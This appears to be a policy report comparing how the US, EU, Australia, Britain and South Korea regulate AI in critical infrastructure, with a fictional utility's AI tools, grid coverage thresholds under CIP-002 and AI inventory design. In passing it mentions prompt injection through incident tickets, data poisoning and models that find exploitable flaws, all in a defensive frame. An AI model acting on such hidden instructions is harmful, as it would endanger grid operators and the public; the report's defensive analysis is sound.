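The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) claims that Trump "eliminated" his predecessor's AI policies on returning to office. That word overstates the change for operators, because both DHS documents had always been voluntary and the revocation released no utility or hospital from a duty. Its main effect was to end the instruction to make the guidelines mandatory. Companies can still use them, but no federal order now supports them, and the 2025 principles from CISA and its partner agencies give more recent advice on operational technology (OT).

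### NIST's planned profile

On 7 April 2026, NIST announced its next cross-sector guidance, a profile for applying the general AI Risk Management Framework to critical infrastructure. The note by Sheh and Stanley describes what the profile should cover but contains no requirements.

Its examples illustrate what NIST considers trustworthy. One is a plant-monitoring system that detects when conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified it. Another is a diagnostic assistant that uses an AI bill of materials, which lists the assistant's models, data and software, to give recommendations that staff can trace and audit. Sheh and Stanley also want systems to degrade gracefully, losing performance gradually and alerting people instead of failing suddenly.

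Some of these goals would be hard for the utility's current tools to meet. The note emphasises deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The utility could test its forecasting model for this fairly easily, but the supplier of its alarm assistant, which uses a language model, might be unable to guarantee the same explanation twice. The note leaves open whether the finished profile will steer operators away from language models for some tasks or accept them with other safeguards.

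The profile is also meant to help operators state their requirements to suppliers. This could matter even without a law, because a small water company with little bargaining power could point to a federal document when negotiating a contract. NIST has invited operators, suppliers and researchers to join a community that will comment on the work. NIST had not announced a draft on its AI programme page by the end of September 2026.

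### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the order responded to new models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws much faster than people. It mainly concerns attackers who use AI and hardly covers errors by AI that an operator has installed.

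The order gives tasks to federal agencies and places no duty on utilities, banks or hospitals. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives, which bind only civilian federal agencies. CISA must also help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and operators could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

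The order creates a voluntary review for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold, and developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Federal News Network reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the change because developers could take part without delaying a release.

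The order's section on these models states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI. The order therefore cannot be the basis for a licensing scheme, but this wording does not ban AI rules for critical operations, as it does not mention using models in a control room. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so FERC could still order NERC to write a standard for AI in control centres. Congress could also still pass a licensing law.

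The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* interprets the executive order as governing AI through cybersecurity, procurement and national security policy instead of separate AI regulations. That approach can protect the fictional utility from an intruder who uses AI to find a flaw in its software, but it does not require anyone to check the forty relay settings that the maintenance agent got wrong.

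### Later White House action

The administration launched the coordination group in July. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the group brings together AI developers, including makers of open-source models, and providers of essential services to share the flaws they discover. The group appears to be the programme the White House now calls Gold Eagle, which began the same month and has the same purpose.

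On 29 September, Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, urged chief executives to monitor AI agents in critical infrastructure, according to *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). This was closer to what a baseline would cover than anything in the June order, but it was only advice.

On 25 November 2026, the White House summarised its recent work in a release, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure*. Most of the release concerns how the government organises and staffs its own cyber defence. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* describes a plan to move White House cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, with no completion date. The release also promotes testing advanced models with technology companies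 and CI Fortify, a CISA initiative to help operators keep essential services running during major disruptions. News reports of the release describe no new AI requirement for operators.

CISA's staffing affects whether any federal baseline would work, since the agency coordinates infrastructure protection across sectors. The White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* notes that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November than in January 2025. If that count already included the 200 recruits, the next 400 would make up less than half of the decline.

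The release also highlights a rule that federal agencies must fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Copying that deadline into a baseline for operators would be risky, because installing a patch without testing it may cause an outage. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report, attributes recent outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies to patches for flaws that AI had found. But waiting too long leaves a flaw open to attackers. The grid's rule of evaluating patches at least every 35 days gives staff more time, perhaps too much now that AI can find flaws so quickly.

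In a further statement on 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. They called for faster upgrades in sectors including energy, finance and health care, but according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they gave no timelines or technical requirements.

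American policy could change again in 2027. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, and Hindustan Times reports that they have criticised the administration as too deferential to technology companies at times.

### The European Union's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the most detailed binding requirements of any regime described here. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including use as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The operator that uses the system is called the "deployer".

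Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems. The examples below assume that the fictional utility is in the EU and that its alarm assistant counts as high-risk.

| Article | Supplier's duty | Example for the alarm assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system against measures chosen in advance | Check whether hundreds of storm alarms make it rank an urgent warning too low |
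| 10: data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data with as few errors as possible | Include storms and rare faults as well as ordinary days |
| 11: documentation | Prepare technical documents that show compliance and keep them current | Describe the language model, the system's design and the test results |
| 12: records | Build in automatic logging of events | Store each ranking so that investigators can reconstruct it |
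| 13: information for operators | Explain the system's accuracy, limits and proper use | Warn that its explanations are less reliable for unfamiliar equipment |
| 14: human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let staff return to an unranked list of alarms |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and resist faults and attacks | Resist false instructions hidden in incident tickets |

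The articles cover both security and safety. Article 15 deals with data poisoning and similar attacks, while Articles 9, 10 and 14 would also help against a hallucination that no attacker caused. Article 14 requires suppliers to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which led the engineer in the relay example to approve a bad batch.

The operator has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent and trained people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the utility found that the assistant posed a risk, it would have to stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. Suppliers must also report serious incidents under Article 73.

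The act requires an alarm assistant to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards, which European standards bodies are writing. A supplier that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. For most systems in critical infrastructure, the supplier assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector. Breaking the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

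These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards were late. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus has moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a product under separate EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

The case for postponement is reasonable, because without standards a supplier would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and a cautious one might withdraw a useful product from Europe. But waiting has a lasting drawback, because the act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private utility that installed the alarm assistant in early 2027 could therefore use it for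 years without Articles 9 to 15 ever applying. Frequent model updates could end the exemption only if they counted as significant design changes.

Even before the AI duties begin, the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires many European operators to manage risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers. Until then, this general approach resembles Australia's.

### Australia's technology-neutral law

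Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 applies to assets in 11 sectors, including energy, water, health care, finance and transport. It applies to electricity networks that serve at least 100,000 customers, so it would cover the fictional utility's network, including the local wires that the North American standards mostly leave out.

The act imposes no duties specific to AI. Its main requirement for many assets is a written risk management programme covering cyber threats, untrustworthy or careless personnel, supply chains, and physical and natural hazards. The operator must minimise or eliminate each material risk "so far as it is reasonably practicable to do so". It must also follow one of several recognised cybersecurity frameworks or an equivalent, and its board must approve an annual report to the government.

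This wording covers some AI risks without naming AI. The rules list remote access to an asset's control or monitoring systems as a material risk, so the utility would have to consider the maintenance agent, which is hosted elsewhere by a supplier and reads data from the utility's equipment. The rules also mention accidental or deliberate manipulation of a critical component, which could include a wrong relay setting.

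The utility is less certain to address drift in the forecasting model. It would have to recognise that a gradual loss of accuracy could interrupt supply, and then decide what was practicable. No provision requires it to test the model each month or practise working without it. The Australian test is stricter than the "reasonable business judgment" wording that FERC removed from the grid standards, because a regulator can dispute an operator's view of what is practicable. But two utilities could still have very different checks on the same product.

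In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relied on existing laws and voluntary guidance. Technology-neutral laws are already in force when a new kind of AI appears, but they depend on operators and inspectors knowing which questions to ask about it.

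### Britain's code and resilience legislation

The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It applies to AI in general, and its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Under the code, developers and organisations that deploy AI should assess threats, keep track of their models and data, secure their supply chains, test before release and monitor the system's behaviour. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has since based its standard EN 304 223 on the code.

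The code is more specific about AI than the Australian act, but it covers security, so it would not stop a supplier from selling an assistant that misjudges alarms.

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 legally require operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to their systems. Regulators commonly judge operators against the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of outcomes from the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre expanded the framework's coverage of AI-related risks in August 2025. Inspectors can therefore ask about AI even though the regulations have no separate AI chapter, and the centre can update the framework without waiting for Parliament.

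The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, extends the 2018 regulations to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. It also lets regulators designate critical suppliers, so the company that hosts the maintenance agent could come under direct supervision if enough essential services depended on it. The bill raises the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It does not set accuracy or testing requirements for AI. Much of the detail depends on secondary legislation.

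### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy supply, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities and transport. Companies that provide such AI must have a risk management plan, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep documents that prove they did so.

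These duties broadly resemble the European ones but are much shorter. They apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services using it, so they cover the supplier of an alarm assistant more clearly than a utility that only uses one. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The fine would matter little financially to a large supplier, though the supplier might still comply to avoid a public order from the ministry.

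### How the approaches compare

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Issued by | Whom it addresses | Legal force | Main demands | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidelines, April 2024 | DHS | US infrastructure owners and operators | Voluntary | Govern, map, measure and manage AI risks | Parent order revoked in 2025 |
| Roles framework, November 2024 | DHS and its advisory board | Operators, developers, cloud providers, civil society and public bodies | Voluntary | A share of responsibility for each group | No mandate to adopt it |
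| Critical-infrastructure profile | NIST | Operators and their suppliers | Voluntary | Not yet written | Concept note only |
| Executive Order 14409 | US president | Federal agencies | Binding on agencies; voluntary for companies | Share software flaws; review advanced models before release | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 | European Union | Mainly suppliers of high-risk AI | Binding, with fines | Risk management, data, records, oversight, accuracy and security | Apply from December 2027 |
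| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Australia | Owners and operators of listed assets | Binding, with penalties | Manage material risks of any kind | In force |
| AI cyber security code | United Kingdom | Developers and organisations deploying AI | Voluntary | 13 security principles | Published in 2025 |
| 2018 regulations and resilience bill | United Kingdom | Essential services; the bill adds key suppliers | Regulations binding, with fines | Appropriate and proportionate security | Regulations in force; much of the bill needs secondary legislation |
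| AI Basic Act | South Korea | Companies providing high-impact AI | Binding, with small fines | Risk plan, explanation, supervision and records | In force; fines suspended |

### Which have been tested

Australia and Britain have the longest practical experience. Australian operators have had to submit annual reports on their risk programmes since 2024, and British regulators have inspected essential services under the 2018 regulations for several years. A 2022 British government review found that just over half of the operators had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since the regulations began. This is modest evidence that a general duty changes behaviour. The review relied partly on operators' own reports, and stronger policies do not necessarily mean fewer failures. The review also predates the spread of language models, so it cannot show whether inspectors would notice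 a badly tested alarm assistant.

The American coordination group has been working since July. Its record could eventually show whether AI companies and operators can find and fix software flaws together, but it will reveal little about whether utilities supervise their own AI properly. There is no public record of which operators followed the two DHS documents or what difference the documents made, partly because nobody had to report.

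Suppliers can prepare for the European high-risk duties, but no authority has yet enforced them against a company that sells AI for a power grid or water system. South Korea's law will probably provide evidence from enforcement sooner, because its government could begin imposing fines in early 2027, while the first European cases cannot arise before December 2027.

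## Deciding which AI systems are covered

A baseline's coverage rule determines which systems its other requirements apply to. If the rule leaves out the fictional utility's alarm assistant, the utility has no duty to test it, restrict its access or report its failures. Lawmakers can define coverage by the organisation that runs a system, the function the system serves or the consequence of its failure.

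### Three ways to draw the line

Organisation tests are the easiest to apply, because a regulator only has to count customers or staff. CIRCIA, the American law on reporting cyber incidents, also starts from the organisation. But size does not distinguish between systems within an organisation, so a size test would treat a utility's tool for drafting job advertisements the same as its alarm assistant.

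With a function test, a supplier can usually tell whether the rule applies before selling a product. But the same product may be harmless at one site and dangerous at another. A consequence test accounts for that difference, although somebody has to estimate the harm, and the estimate may determine how much work that person's employer must do.

| Rule | Basis | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Organisation | For electricity, a network serving at least 100,000 customers |
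| Britain's 2018 regulations | Organisation | For electricity distribution, the potential to disrupt supply to more than 250,000 consumers |
| EU's NIS2 Directive | Organisation | A listed sector and, with some exceptions, at least 50 staff or both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million |
| EU's AI Act, Annex III, point 2 | Function | AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
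| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Function and consequence | AI in a listed field that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights |
| CIP-002 | Consequence | A computer whose loss or misuse could affect the bulk power system within 15 minutes |
| CIP-014 | Consequence | A high-voltage substation whose loss could cause instability or cascading outages |

### What happened when utilities decided for themselves

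The first version of CIP-002 combined a consequence test with self-assessment. Each utility used its own method to list its critical assets and the computers essential to them ("critical cyber assets"), and each item it listed gave the utility more work.

On 7 April 2009, NERC's chief security officer wrote to the industry about a survey covering the second half of 2008. The letter, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), reported that only 31% of the companies that responded had identified a critical asset and 23% a critical cyber asset. The share that had identified a critical asset was 29% among owners and operators of power stations and just under 63% among owners of transmission lines and substations.

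Assante partly expected the 31% figure, because most of the smaller companies on NERC's register owned nothing that deserved the highest priority. He was more worried about the generation and transmission figures, and equipment counts support his concern. According to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011), utilities had classed only half of all substations rated at 300 kilovolts or more as critical in 2009, a result that small companies with nothing important to protect cannot explain.

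Assante suggested that companies had omitted assets because engineers design the grid to survive the loss of any single large component. A utility that considered its substations one at a time could conclude in good faith that none was critical, but an attacker could misuse the devices in several substations at once. Assante also suspected that companies had started with an empty list and added assets to it. He recommended a "rule out" approach instead, in which every asset counts as critical until the company shows otherwise.

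FERC (2009) called the results "of significant concern" and noted that it had already told NERC to arrange outside review of the lists. NERC (2011) was also concerned about large differences between regions, which suggested that companies were interpreting the same wording differently.

In February 2011, NERC proposed replacing the companies' own methods with 17 fixed criteria. For example, any power station of at least 1,500 megawatts and any transmission equipment operating at 500 kilovolts or more would count as critical. FERC's 2011 proposal reports that the number of 500-kilovolt substations classed as critical would rise from 270 to 437. Utilities had therefore left out more than a third of the grid's largest substations. The number of critical control centres would rise from 425 to 553, or 74% of the total. However, the criteria would cover fewer generators below 300 megavolt-amperes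 than the utilities had named themselves.

FERC approved the criteria in April 2012, but Version 5 replaced them before they took effect. Fixed thresholds became binding in July 2016, more than seven years after Assante's letter.

### How CIP-002 assigns high, medium and low impact

A utility now applies CIP-002 in two steps, starting with the 15-minute test. Having a backup does not exempt a computer from this test. The time limit excludes systems such as the one that manages a power station's coal deliveries, which the station needs but can run without for a while.

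The utility then assigns an impact category according to what the computers control. High-impact systems include those at a control centre that balances supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation. Medium-impact systems include those at 500-kilovolt substations and those that could disable 1,500 megawatts at one power station.

If a substation between 200 and 499 kilovolts connects to at least three others, the utility assigns 700 points to each of its lines below 300 kilovolts and 1,300 to each line above that. If the total exceeds 3,000, the substation's systems are classified as medium impact and must meet much stricter requirements. A substation with four 230-kilovolt lines scores 2,800, so its systems remain low impact. Adding a fifth 230-kilovolt line raises the score to 3,500 and makes them medium impact.

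The numbers are approximate, but there are reasons behind them. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), the order approving the 17 criteria, explains that NERC based the 1,500-megawatt threshold on the reserves that grid operators keep for sudden losses of supply. NERC estimated that the threshold would cover about 146 generators with 29% of American generating capacity.

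The next version, CIP-002-8, extends the points system to control centres run by transmission companies. According to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026), NERC set the line between the low and medium categories at 6,000 points after a field test involving 22 companies. Centres that mainly serve local customers can qualify for a lower category through an exclusion. CIP-002-8 takes effect in 2028, along with the virtualization changes described in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

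CIP-002-8 also redefines "control centre" in a way that would be useful for AI. Companies had disagreed about whether "control" meant the authority or the ability to operate equipment. Under the new definition, a transmission owner has a control centre if it has the *capability* to control equipment at two or more locations. By the same logic, an AI agent whose account can change relay settings would count as controlling them, even if it is instructed only to propose changes.

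Some vagueness remains. In a 2013 blog post, *My Final Fantasy CIP-002-5*, the specialist Alrich complained that the criteria classify "assets", a word NERC had not formally defined. NERC's *CIP-002-8* still requires utilities to identify each site that contains low-impact systems, but does not require them to list the systems themselves. A utility could therefore comply without knowing that one of those systems contains AI.

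### The EU's safety-component test

Point 2 of Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI "intended to be used as safety components" in the services shown in the table above. Point 2 does not list banks or hospitals, but other parts of the act cover some of their systems, such as AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or prioritises emergency patients.

The act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The second part of the definition is very broad, because the failure of almost anything important in a power grid could endanger somebody.

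Recital 55, which explains point 2 but is not binding, is narrower. It describes systems that *directly* protect infrastructure, people or property but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

Under the recital's wording, an AI system that monitors a water main for dangerous pressure is a safety component because water would still flow without it. A system that runs the pumps could fall outside the description because the service depends on it, even though its failure might do more damage. A regulator could rely on the second half of the definition to cover the pump system, but a supplier reading the recital could reasonably conclude that it is not covered.

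Article 6(3) also exempts a system listed in Annex III from being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The supplier makes this judgement itself and must document it. This resembles the grid's original arrangement, in which the company that would bear the cost of a classification also decided it. However, the European supplier must give its reasons to an authority on request, and its product is presumed high-risk because it is listed in Annex III.

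The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026 but missed that date. Examples would matter more here than in a law with numerical thresholds, because whether a system is covered depends on words such as "directly" and "significant".

### Classifying the utility's three systems

The table assumes that each law applies to the fictional utility and that the alarm assistant runs in a control centre with medium-impact systems.

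| System | Organisation test (Australia) | Function test (EU's AI Act) | Consequence test (CIP-002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load-forecasting model | Covered | Probably not | Probably not |
| Alarm assistant | Covered | Probably | Probably, as medium impact |
| Maintenance agent | Covered | Uncertain | Probably not, although the relays may be |

The alarm assistant is the easiest to classify. It resembles the water-pressure monitor in Recital 55, and if it hid a transformer warning, damage could follow within minutes. CIP-002 does not let the utility exclude a system because an alternative exists, even if staff can always return to the unranked list.

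The maintenance agent is harder to classify because it works one step away from the equipment. A protective relay directly protects a line, but the agent only proposes the relay's settings, so whether European rules cover it depends on how broadly "directly" is interpreted. Under CIP-002, the relay meets the 15-minute test because its failure during a fault has an immediate effect. The agent, however, could be offline for a week without anyone outside the maintenance department noticing, and a wrong setting it proposed might remain harmless for months, until the next fault.

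Both the European and North American tests would probably miss the forecasting model, because it doesn't directly protect anything and staff have hours to correct a next-day forecast. Yet a bad enough forecast could force the utility to disconnect customers. The 15-minute limit works well for an intruder who opens circuit breakers but poorly for drift, because the error grows slowly and the staff who could correct it don't know about it.

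A baseline could extend the limit to 24 hours, which would cover the forecasting model and a lot of scheduling and office software. It could instead cover any system whose error would probably cause harm before staff noticed. That wording fits all three of the utility's systems better, but engineers could disagree about what staff would notice.

### Hard cases

Suppose the maintenance agent is an advisory tool, and engineers have accepted all of the last 400 settings it proposed. A person formally makes every decision, but the agent may be making them in practice. The acceptance rate is not enough to tell, because engineers who checked every proposal would also accept all 400 if all were correct.

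A simpler rule would be to assume that staff accept the worst advice the tool could plausibly give, and to classify the tool by the resulting harm. This applies Assante's "rule out" approach to human review. An operator could then argue for a lower category by showing that its staff catch planted errors. The rule would cover many advisory tools, but those that could cause only minor harm would still fall in the lowest category.

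A utility's general office assistant that summarises emails might also be able to search network diagrams and incident tickets. Its supplier never intended it as a safety component, so point 2 of Annex III to the AI Act would not apply at first. If the utility began using it to decide which equipment to switch off, Article 25 could make the utility the legal provider of a high-risk system. This might happen without any formal decision, for example if an engineer on a night shift asks the assistant which equipment to switch off.

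The assistant would also fail the 15-minute test, although CIP-004 and CIP-011 might restrict the information it can see. FERC's 2011 proposal suggested classifying computers by their connections and their potential to compromise the grid instead of by the equipment they serve. Under that approach, the assistant's access would be enough to bring it under security requirements. Requirements to test the accuracy of its advice could wait until the utility allowed staff to use it for operations. Separate coverage tests for security and safety make the rule longer, but they avoid holding an email tool to the same testing requirements as a system that runs a substation.

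A software update might add AI-generated alarm summaries to control-room software that a utility bought years ago. If the software runs on a medium-impact system, the existing security requirements apply to the new feature immediately, because CIP-002 classifies the computer and everything on it. But the utility might never consider whether the summaries are accurate. CIP-002 requires it to review its classifications only once every 15 months, and the review concerns the computer's effect on the grid, which may not have changed.

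A baseline for AI would therefore need to specify which changes trigger a new classification, as well as requiring regular reviews. For example, it could require operators to classify a system again before they switch on a new AI function or give an existing one new permissions. This would work only if suppliers announced new functions and let customers leave them off.

**Many small systems that share one model.** If 40 companies each used the same model to control 150 megawatts of batteries, each would be far below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but together they would control 6,000 megawatts, four times the threshold. If a faulty update made every copy of the model discharge its batteries at the wrong moment, the result would be a single, very large failure on the grid.

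Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk, meaning that a compromise of shared data, models or update channels can affect organisations that otherwise have no connection. In 2009, Assante gave a similar warning about shared digital equipment. An example from ordinary software came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. There is much less evidence about shared AI models in grid equipment. Copies of one model might behave differently with different companies' data and settings, which would limit the damage.

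None of the tests in the table counts how many systems depend on the same model. FERC approved CIP-003-11, which raises the minimum requirements for everyone, partly to reduce a related risk, that of a coordinated attack through many low-impact systems. Better passwords would help against such an attack but not against a shared model that is wrong everywhere at once. No single battery owner can see that risk, because it doesn't know who else uses the model. A regulator would have to collect that information from operators or suppliers and would need the power to put a widely shared model in a higher category.

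### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

Experience with the power grid favours fixed thresholds. They extended coverage to important equipment that utilities had left out, and FERC also expected them to make compliance easier to check. Checking systems against the thresholds takes little time. FERC estimated in 2026 that CIP-002-8 would add about two hours of paperwork for each of 1,573 companies and four hours for another 100. This excludes the much larger cost of protecting a system that moves into a higher category.

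Fixed thresholds also stop one company's lenient judgement from putting other companies at risk. FERC made this "weakest link" argument in 2011, since an attacker who enters one utility's network may be able to reach another's. The argument is weaker for AI mistakes that involve no attacker, because they often stay within one company, but it applies again when companies share a model.

Utilities objected that size is a poor measure of importance. NV Energy, a Nevada utility, told FERC that a 500-kilovolt line at the edge of the network might matter very little to the wider grid. Hydro-Québec wanted to keep individual risk assessments alongside the thresholds. FERC rejected both objections in its 2012 order, mainly because it thought the thresholds still covered too little. NV Energy was probably right about some individual lines, but protecting a few lines unnecessarily was a minor problem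 compared with missing 167 of the largest substations.

A more serious objection is that a published threshold tells attackers which equipment has no mandatory protection, as FERC itself had warned in 2011. The regional entity for the south-central states also pointed out that a small control centre could give an intruder a route into a large one. FERC agreed that later standards should consider such connections. In the meantime, utilities could protect more equipment voluntarily, but neither FERC nor NERC could extend the mandatory protections to an asset below the threshold.

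AI has no unit that corresponds to a megawatt or a kilovolt. Model size is a poor substitute, because a tiny model inside a controller can do more damage than a huge one that summarises meetings. A workable alternative is to give an AI system the same impact category as the most important equipment it can change or advise on in real time. The baseline would then use thresholds that engineers already understand. Sectors without such thresholds would have to create their own, perhaps based on the number of patients, passengers or payments affected.

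CIP-002 moved toward fixed thresholds, which may make it an exception in grid regulation. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025), a law journal article, describes 20 years of grid regulation as a move from rigid thresholds to flexible frameworks based on risk.

FERC is still wary of letting utilities use their own judgement without oversight. In March 2026, it approved wording that lets them skip a requirement when a system technically cannot meet it. But FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) ordered NERC to write criteria for using the exception and to make utilities report each use, though it did not require approval in advance. A similar arrangement could suit AI systems whose operators believe the normal category is too high.

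CIP-014, the standard for physically protecting substations, combines thresholds and judgement more fully. According to Reliamag, voltage and the number of connections determine which substations an owner must study. The owner then assesses which of them could cause widespread outages, and an unaffiliated expert verifies the assessment. Owners repeat the study every 30 months if they have previously found a critical site, and every 60 months otherwise.

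After attacks on substations in 2022 and 2023, NERC concluded that the fixed screen was adequate but promised to clarify how owners should carry out the assessment, which depended on judgement and needed repair even though an outside expert checked it. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves New Reliability Standards to Improve Physical Security Assessment* (2026) reports that FERC approved a revised standard on 10 September 2026.

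An equivalent rule for AI would automatically cover any system that can change high- or medium-impact equipment or advises staff on it in real time. Operators would assess their other AI systems and give reasons for leaving any out, and an outside reviewer would check a sample. The utility's alarm assistant and maintenance agent would be covered automatically if they deal with high- or medium-impact equipment. Whether the forecasting model is covered would depend on the operator's assessment, so the reviewer would need to understand both electricity demand and how models lose accuracy. A small water company might struggle to find or afford such a reviewer, which is a good reason to limit the number of systems that need individual judgement.

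## Inventories of AI systems

An operator can classify only the AI systems it knows it has. An AI inventory is an up-to-date record of every AI system the operator has, including each system's purpose, owner, supplier, access and degree of human oversight. Testing, access checks and incident reporting would not cover a system missing from the inventory, much as the grid's other security standards did not cover substations missing from utilities' early lists of critical assets.

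### What the other requirements take from it

Suppose a model developer announces on a Friday afternoon that one version of its language model follows instructions hidden in documents. The fictional utility needs to know that evening whether its alarm assistant uses that version. If its records list only the supplier's name, it has to call the supplier and wait for an answer, perhaps until Monday. In the meantime, it must either leave the assistant running or switch it off as a precaution.

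People with other duties need different details from the inventory. The engineer who runs the quarterly access check needs a list of the accounts that AI systems use. After an incident, investigators need to know which version was running at the time, and control-room staff need to know who has the authority to switch the system off.

In August 2025, CISA and partner agencies published *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity*, a voluntary guide to help operators of industrial equipment keep inventories of their operational technology (OT). It advises operators to put someone in charge of the inventory, find equipment through physical inspection and a network survey, and keep each device's record current until the device leaves service. The details it ranks highest include each device's manufacturer, model, network address, location, user accounts and criticality.

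Those details suit a relay much better than an AI agent. The utility's maintenance agent runs on a supplier's servers, so an inspector walking through the substation would never find it, and a network survey would show only an account and a connection to an outside address. A device list also would not record what data the agent reads or who reviews its proposals. An AI inventory therefore has to supplement the equipment list, with links between the two, so that an engineer who looks up a relay can see that an agent proposes its settings.

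### A complete entry

Vague inventory entries are nearly useless. If an entry says only that an AI agent "supports maintenance", it would still be accurate if the agent began proposing relay settings, whereas a precise purpose lets the owner notice that the agent's use has changed. "Human in the loop" is just as vague, because it describes both an engineer who recalculates every setting and one who approves each one with a click.

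Permissions need particular care, and the entry should record both what the system's account can technically do and what its instructions allow. The entry below is for the fictional maintenance agent.

| Field | Entry on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Status | In use since March 2026 |
| Purpose | Finds equipment that needs attention, opens work orders and proposes settings for protective relays |
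| Restrictions | Staff must not use it for switching decisions during an outage |
| Impact category | Medium, the category of the most important relays it advises on |
| Owner | Head of substation maintenance, who can suspend it without asking anyone |
| Supplier and hosting | Supplier's name, contract number and emergency telephone number; runs in two named data centres |
| Model and version | Supplier's agent software, version 4.2, built on another company's language model. The supplier has not disclosed that model's version; the utility asked on 9 November |
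| Data it reads | Hourly copies of equipment readings, maintenance records since 2011, manuals and the supplier's relay database |
| Data that leaves the utility | Readings and substation names, which the supplier keeps for 90 days |
| Tool permissions | Can open and edit work orders and add settings to an approval queue. Cannot approve settings; the utility confirmed this on 3 November by trying it with the agent's account |
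| Connection to OT | Indirect. It reads a copy of the data outside the control network; after an engineer's approval, a separate program loads settings onto the relays |
| Human oversight | One protection engineer approves each batch of up to 40 settings. A full batch takes about six minutes. Engineers accepted all of the last 400 proposals |
| Fallback | Engineers calculate settings with their older software and schedule work from the calendar. They last practised this for two days in September |
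| Last test and known limits | Tested in August on past cases; not tested on relay types bought since 2024 |
| Linked entries | Approval queue, work-order system and the relays concerned |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or earlier after a listed change |

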